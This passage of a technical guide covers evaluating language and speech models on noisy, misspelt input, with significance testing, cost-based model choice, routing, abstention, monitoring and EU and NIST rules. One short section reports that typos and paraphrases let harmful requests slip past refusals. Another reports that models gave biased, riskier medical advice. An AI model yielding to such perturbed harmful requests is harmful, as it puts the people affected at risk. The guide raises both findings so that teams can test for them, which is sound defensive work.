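The same reasoning gives the size of test needed. If the models disagree on a share q of messages, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(q / n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, d must be 2.8 standard errors, so

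n = 7.84 × q / d²

If the models disagree on 20% of messages and the team wants to detect a difference of 2 points, it needs 7.84 × 0.2 / 0.02², or about 3,900 messages. A and B disagree on 11%, so the team would need about 8,600 messages to confirm a 1-point lead. If it tested A and B on different messages, it would need about 21,600 for each model to confirm the same lead. Most of the studies described so far used far fewer messages, so the differences of a point or two that they report are weak evidence.

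McNemar's test works only for answers that are right or wrong. For macro-F1, BLEU or word error rate, the team can use a paired bootstrap, as Mansoor and colleagues did. A program draws a new set of messages at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models' scores on it. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives the margin of error.

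Comparing many candidates makes a lucky result more likely. Mansoor and colleagues checked whether 13 system configurations did worse on names than on other words. Six gaps looked significant when tested separately, but only one did after a Holm correction. This correction compares the smallest of the 13 p-values with 5% / 13, the next smallest with 5% / 12, and so on until one fails.

If the errors are simulated, the team should also generate them several times with different random seeds and give all the models the same versions. Náplava and colleagues used five seeds. With k noisy versions of each of n messages, the standard error of the difference between two models is

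√((v₁ + v₂ / k) / n)

Here v₁ is the variance between messages and v₂ is the variance between versions of one message. Extra seeds reduce only v₂'s contribution to the error, so testing five versions each of 1,000 messages gives a less precise estimate than testing 5,000 different messages.

### Counting the answers that change

As the brittleness example showed, many answers can change while accuracy stays the same, because the drop is only a difference:

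drop = share that go from right to wrong − share that go from wrong to right

Model A's 8-point drop could mean that 8% of its answers became wrong, or that 18% became wrong and 10% became right. The flip rate is the share of all answers that change, including changes from one wrong answer to another. Zhao and Yang measured it in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) by adding false health claims to questions. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8. With 300 questions, that 2-point gap may be due to chance.

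Zhang, Koyejo and Yang studied the problem in more detail in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026). They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. This isn't input noise in the sense of typos, but it shouldn't affect the answers either. Each model answered every question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it. The researchers calculated the average size of the change in accuracy per question, whether up or down, and the average drop among the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. Since answers vary even when the question stays the same, they estimated how large both figures would be by chance and subtracted those estimates. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points, for models answering without step-by-step reasoning.

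| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in average | Change per question, either direction | Fall on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by about 20 points. Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the questions that different models got wrong because of the extra text. A team therefore can't reuse one model's list of fragile messages to test every candidate.

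For each candidate, the support team should list the messages that the model gets right in their corrected form but wrong as originally written, and sort them by desk. If most of them are cancellations, the candidate may be unsuitable even if its average is good. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the team should also run the corrected messages twice, because some answers will change even without noise in the input.

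### A worked selection

Suppose the support team receives 100,000 typed messages a month, of about 20 words each. It is considering models A and B, which it can run on its own server, and C, a larger commercial model. The team draws 4,000 messages at random, corrects them, and labels each with the desk that resolved the case. At 30 seconds a message, the corrections take one person about 33 hours.

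The table shows the measured noise and each model's accuracy on the messages as customers wrote them.

| Wrong words per message | Share of messages | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 92% | 86% | 93% |
| 1 | 20% | 88% | 84.5% | 91% |
| 2 | 15% | 84% | 83% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 76% | 80% | 84% |
| **Expected score** | | **88.4%** | **84.7%** | **91.1%** |

B has the smallest drop but the lowest expected score. It beats A only on the noisiest tenth of messages, and an average of 4.5% of words are wrong, well below the 12% at which B overtakes A. If the share of messages with four wrong words doubled and the share of clean ones fell to match, A would still outscore B, 86.8% to 84.1%, and C would score 90.2%.

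C leads A by 2.7 points. Only C is right on 294 messages and only A is right on 186, so McNemar's test gives 108² / 480, or 24.3. The lead is clearly real, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 3.8 points. The team also reads the 186 messages that only A got right and finds no desk or type of customer for which C does especially badly.

Staff spend about $1 of working time on each misrouted message. The monthly costs are then:

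| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted messages | 11,600 | 15,350 | 8,900 |
| Cost of misrouting | $11,600 | $15,350 | $8,900 |
| Cost of running the model | $200 | $200 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$11,800** | **$15,550** | **$10,900** |

C is the best of the three, and its advantage in accuracy is well established, but it saves only about $900 a month compared with A. Given the margin of error in its lead, the result could be anything from a loss of about $200 to a saving of $2,000.

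The team therefore rejects B and tries noise training on A before paying for C. A would match C's total cost if training raised its expected score by 0.9 points, to 89.3%. If training recovers half of the loss to typos and lowers the score on clean messages by half a point, as assumed earlier, A would reach about 89.9% and cost about $10,300 a month, plus the cost of the training. The team tests the retrained model on the same 4,000 messages, which it has kept out of training, and buys C if the score is below 89.3%.

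## How should a deployed system be run once the model is chosen?

A team should set a separate accuracy target for each channel and user group, because average accuracy can be good even when accuracy for one group is much worse. It should also decide in advance how to handle messages the model is likely to get wrong, and at what noise level it will reconsider its choice of model.

### What the average hides

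Input from some customers contains far more errors than input from others. In the collections of corrected writing described earlier, learners of Czech made nearly four times as many errors as Czech school pupils. Speech recognisers also made more mistakes with second-language speakers than with native ones. People probably also type worse when they are panicking about a stolen card than when they are asking about opening hours.

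Suppose second-language writers send 10% of the support team's messages. The table splits the traffic from the worked selection between these writers and everyone else, assuming that a model does equally well on any two messages with the same number of wrong words.

| | Second-language writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong words | 10% | 60% |
| 1 wrong word | 20% | 20% |
| 2 wrong words | 30% | 13% |
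| 4 wrong words | 40% | 7% |
| **Score of A** | **82.4%** | **89.1%** |
| **Score of B** | **82.4%** | **84.9%** |
| **Score of C** | **87.8%** | **91.5%** |

Model A's average is still 88.4%, but it misroutes about one in six messages from second-language writers and one in nine from everyone else. If the team required at least 85% for every group, A would fail and C would pass. The noise-trained version of A would also pass, with about 87%, if training helped as much as the team assumed.

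Only about 400 of the team's 4,000 test messages come from second-language writers, so A's score for this group has a standard error of 1.9 points. The team therefore can't be sure that A misses the target. The team would need about 1,450 messages from this group to reduce the standard error to 1 point.

### Typos and treatment advice

A model's average score can also stay stable while the kind of mistake it makes changes. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych et al., 2025) altered patients' messages in ways that shouldn't affect medical advice. The study used 61 questions attached to cancer-patient summaries written by GPT-4 and 147 posts from a Reddit health forum. It made nine versions of each, including ones with typos, extra spaces, uncertain wording, dramatic wording, and the patient's gender swapped or removed.

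GPT-4, two Llama 3 models, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times. The smaller Llama model then labeled whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or have something like a lab test. Because a model can give different advice when it receives the same message twice, the researchers subtracted the changes that appeared when they repeated the original.

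The table shows results in percentage points for the question about managing at home. The last column includes only cases with a clinician's answer for comparison, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it.

| Alteration | Advice changed, either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
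| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos made the advice less stable, but only the other alterations clearly shifted it towards managing at home. The university's own article, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, describes a 7 to 9% increase in advice to self-manage, but in the paper that figure is the share of advice that changed in either direction. The paper gives an average shift towards managing at home of 4.6 points across all nine alterations, although its figures for each alteration average 3.8.

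Overall accuracy on these cases didn't change, so a clinic that tracked only accuracy would have noticed nothing. In a separate test on 1,333 exam-style and skin cases, typos did lower the models' diagnostic accuracy by about 7%.

The alterations also affected women and men differently. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. Under most alterations, they were more likely to wrongly advise women against seeing a clinician. Advice about managing at home often varied more for men, but women were still more likely to get the harmful error. Gourabathina and colleagues removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. They found similar gaps between the patients a model took for women and those it took for men.

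The models are now old, and programs produced all the alterations, so no real second-language writers or anxious patients took part. A language model also coded the answers. But MIT News reports follow-up work in which the same alterations didn't affect human clinicians' accuracy. That suggests the altered messages still contained what a reader needed, and that a better model could avoid many of these errors.

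### Typos and refusals

Errors can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) gave several open-weight models harmful requests altered with typos, paraphrases and other changes that kept the meaning. After the changes, the models refused some requests they had previously answered unsafely, and gave unsafe answers to some they had previously refused.

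The overall refusal rate, like average accuracy, can hide such changes. A team that runs a public chatbot should therefore repeat its safety tests with misspelt requests, and count separately how many change from refused to answered and how many from answered to refused. It should test harmless requests too, because needless refusals are also failures, and people who make more typing errors might get more of them.

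### When one error costs more than another

Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a needed visit does much more harm than recommending a needless one. When one kind of error does more harm than another, the robust model can be the better choice even at a noise level where it is still less accurate.

In an invented example, a clinic receives 1,000 messages, 200 of which need an appointment. It counts failing to book a needed appointment as ten times as bad as booking an unnecessary one.

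| | Missed | Needless | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, clean text | 20 | 40 | 94% | 240 |
| Robust model, clean text | 25 | 65 | 91% | 315 |
| Baseline, 10% of words wrong | 40 | 50 | 91% | 450 |
| Robust model, 10% of words wrong | 30 | 70 | 90% | 370 |

With 10% of words wrong, the baseline is still more accurate than the robust model but costs more, because the mistakes that noise adds to its output are mostly missed appointments. If both models' errors grow linearly with noise, the models are equally accurate with 15% of words wrong and equally costly with about 5% wrong. The cost ratio doesn't have to be exact, because at 10% noise the robust model is cheaper whenever a missed appointment costs more than twice as much as a needless one.

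Before switching models, the clinic should try making the baseline recommend appointments more readily. If that prevented 10 of the 40 missed appointments and added 20 needless ones, the baseline would match the robust model. The clinic should set each model's threshold according to how serious it considers missed and needless appointments before comparing the models.

### Can the system use both models?

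A team can use routing, which sends clean messages to the baseline and noisy ones to the robust model. Routing needs a noise detector that uses little compute, such as a program that counts words missing from a dictionary that includes the team's product names. The detector will miss some noisy messages and flag some clean ones.

Let p be the share of messages that are noisy, m the share of noisy messages the detector misses, and f the share of clean messages it wrongly flags. As before, Gc is the baseline's lead on clean messages and Gn the robust model's lead on noisy ones. Routing beats the baseline alone when

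p × (1 − m) × Gn > (1 − p) × f × Gc

and it beats the robust model alone when

(1 − p) × (1 − f) × Gc > p × m × Gn

Solving both for p gives the range in which routing is better than either model:

f × Gc / (f × Gc + (1 − m) × Gn) < p < (1 − f) × Gc / ((1 − f) × Gc + m × Gn)

Such a range exists whenever m + f is less than 1, that is, whenever the detector flags noisy messages more often than clean ones. For models A and B, with 20% of words wrong in the noisy messages, Gc is 6 points and Gn is 4. If the detector misses 20% of noisy messages and flags 10% of clean ones, routing is best when between 16% and 87% of messages are noisy.

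| Share of noisy messages | A alone | B alone | Routing | Routing with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.4% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| 30% | 87.2% | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| 60% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 80.4% | 81.2% |

Routing helps most when the two models have similar overall scores. It would do little for the support team, since B beats A only on the noisiest tenth of its messages. Even a perfect detector of those messages would add only 0.4 points to the overall score, worth $400 a month, and running B costs $200. If noise training raised A's score on those messages from 76 to 84%, as the team hopes, A would beat B on them too, and the team would have no reason to send any messages to B.

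Routing to a stronger but more expensive model can make more sense, because a false alarm then costs only money. Model C beats the original A at every noise level and costs about 2 cents a message. With a perfect detector, keeping error-free messages on A and sending the rest to C would bring the total monthly cost to about $10,550, compared with $11,800 for A alone and $10,900 for C alone. With the imperfect detector, the total would be about $10,850, which reduces the saving over C alone from about $350 to about $50.

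The detector can also keep a correction step from damaging clean text. In the earlier estimate, where 14% of searches contain errors, correcting every search with Claude Haiku reduced the share of error-free searches from 86% to 52%. If the imperfect detector chose which searches to correct, the share would rise to about 87%. But unusual names are likely to confuse both the detector and the corrector. If Haiku spoiled every error-free search that the detector flagged, the share would fall to 83%.

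A dictionary check won't catch a transcript that reads "I can log in" when the caller said "can't", because every word is valid. For speech, the team can choose the model based on the input channel, which it knows without a detector. In the Bangla experiment, sending newspaper text to XLM-R Large and transcripts to Gemma would have gained about 1.3 points over XLM-R Large alone on an equal mixture of the two, but training XLM-R Large on transcripts gained far more.

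*Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) tests how noise affects routers that choose a model by the content of a question. When 30% of characters were corrupted, a router that looks for simple text patterns lost 1.4 points, while those that use sentence embeddings lost about 1 point. The pattern-based router was still the most accurate at every noise level.

These losses are small, but they concern the choice of model rather than the final answer. In a related test with typos and rewordings, the researchers reused the models' scores on the clean questions, so the result doesn't show whether the chosen model could answer the altered ones. *RouterArena* (2025), which compares routers, includes robustness to altered questions among its five measures, and *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) tests routers on five kinds of alteration, including typos. A team that buys a general-purpose router can use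 such tests, but must still check whether routing by noise level helps its own service.

### When should the model ask, or leave the message to a person?

When a message is missing information, no model can restore it, but the system can ask the customer. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 callers whose transcripts read "I can log in" had really said "can't". Asking all 100 callers "Are you able to log in?" would prevent those 30 errors. If a misrouted message costs $1, asking is worthwhile when each question costs less than 30 cents in time and annoyance.

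A user's reply to a clarifying question can contain errors too, so a choice between two buttons is safer than another typed answer. When delay is dangerous, such as when a message might describe a heart attack, the system should take the safer action first and ask afterwards.

The system can also abstain, which means passing the message to a person without answering. The usual rule relies on the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. If an error costs e and a person's time costs h, the system should abstain when

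confidence < 1 − h / e

If each error costs $1 and a person's time costs 25 cents a message, the team would pass every message with a confidence below 75% to a person.

This rule works only if the confidence is calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration on clean text doesn't guarantee calibration on noisy text. Suppose answers with 80% confidence are right that often on clean messages but only 65% of the time on messages with several typos. A noisy message then has an expected error cost of 35 cents, more than the 25 cents for a person, but the rule still lets the model answer. Input errors that produce a valid sentence are even harder to handle, because the text contains no sign of a mistake that could lower the model's confidence.

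The team can group the model's answers on its test messages by confidence and noise level, then compare the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. If accuracy falls short of confidence in the noisy groups, the team can set a higher confidence threshold for them. For calls, the speech recogniser's confidence may also help, since it comes from the audio.

Abstaining raises the accuracy of the remaining answers, so the team should compare models at the same share of messages answered. It should also record that share for each group of writers. If the system abstains on a third of second-language writers' messages and a tenth of everyone else's, the accuracy figures may look equal while second-language writers wait much longer for help.

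### Monitoring the noise and the score

The team has to keep measuring the noise level of its traffic and the model's score on that traffic. The score is often harder to measure. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected views from more than ten US agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. They report that gradual changes in the data are difficult to detect and that correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

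The support team can see in its ticket system within days which desk resolved each case, but a clinic may never find out that a patient it told to stay at home needed treatment. The clinic's most harmful errors can therefore be missing from its records.

A team without automatic labels can use the noise level as an early warning that the score is dropping. If it checks 400 messages a month by hand, a score near 90% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a real drop of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. The average noise level from the same messages has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the noise-trained A loses 0.4 points for each extra 1% of wrong words, this adds an uncertainty of only 0.2 points to the expected score. This method won't detect a drop with another cause, such as a new product that the model doesn't recognise, so the team still needs some labels.

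The team can use the same slope to decide when to choose a model again. If the noise-trained A scores 89.9% with 4.5% of words wrong, its score will fall to a team's minimum of 88% when about 9% of words are wrong. The team might repeat the full test at 7%, to allow for sampling error and the time a replacement takes, and commit to choosing again if the average share of wrong words reaches 9%. Experts at the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe also wanted such limits, with a review or correction when a system crosses them. Each group needs its own limit, because a sharp rise in wrong words in one small channel barely changes the overall average.

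Some changes call for a new test straight away, whatever the monthly figures show.

| Change | What may happen | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New channel | Different errors and shorter messages | Noise level and score on that channel |
| New keyboard or autocorrect | Fewer misspellings but more wrong, valid words | A sample corrected by hand |
| New speech recogniser or settings | More missing words, even with a lower word error rate | Transcripts checked against the audio |
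| New model version | A different drop, even with the same clean score | All candidates' test messages, original and corrected |

Autocorrect can mislead an automatic monitor. If phones start turning "refnd" into "remand" instead of leaving it misspelt, a dictionary check will find fewer errors even though the messages have become harder to understand. The monthly sample corrected by hand would reveal this.

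Commercial models can change when the developer updates them, so the team should stay on a fixed version where the supplier allows it. Before switching to a new version, the team should run it alongside the old one on the same messages. It should also add recent messages to the test set from time to time so that the set represents current customers.

### What the law and standards ask for

In the European Union, the main requirement is *Article 15* of the AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems, such as one that decides which emergency patients to treat first. A tool that sorts billing questions is unlikely to be high-risk.

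Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and keep it consistent throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those from its interaction with people, which seems to cover typing errors. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, and such a plan could include passing unclear messages to a person.

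The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date on which Article 15 applies to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the model might count as such a change, so a provider should get legal advice before doing so. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, providers of high-risk systems must also maintain a monitoring plan, and the Commission must issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

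The same regulation affects how a team measures scores by group. The EU strictly protects data on ethnic origin or health. The new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. A support team can often avoid using such data by comparing channels or levels of noise instead.

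In the United States, NIST's framework for managing AI risks is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A system can meet that definition and still be inaccurate, for example if it sends every message to billing. The framework treats accuracy as a separate requirement and notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. It recommends realistic test data and attention to the failures that do most harm, and suggests reporting results separately for different parts of the data.

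The accompanying playbook, NIST's *Measure*, is more practical. It recommends setting acceptable limits in advance, raising an alert when inputs differ from the test data, and deciding beforehand how to respond, such as with human review or a warning to users. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. Neither the NIST documents nor Article 15 set a minimum score or a maximum drop, so each team has to choose its own figures and be able to justify them.
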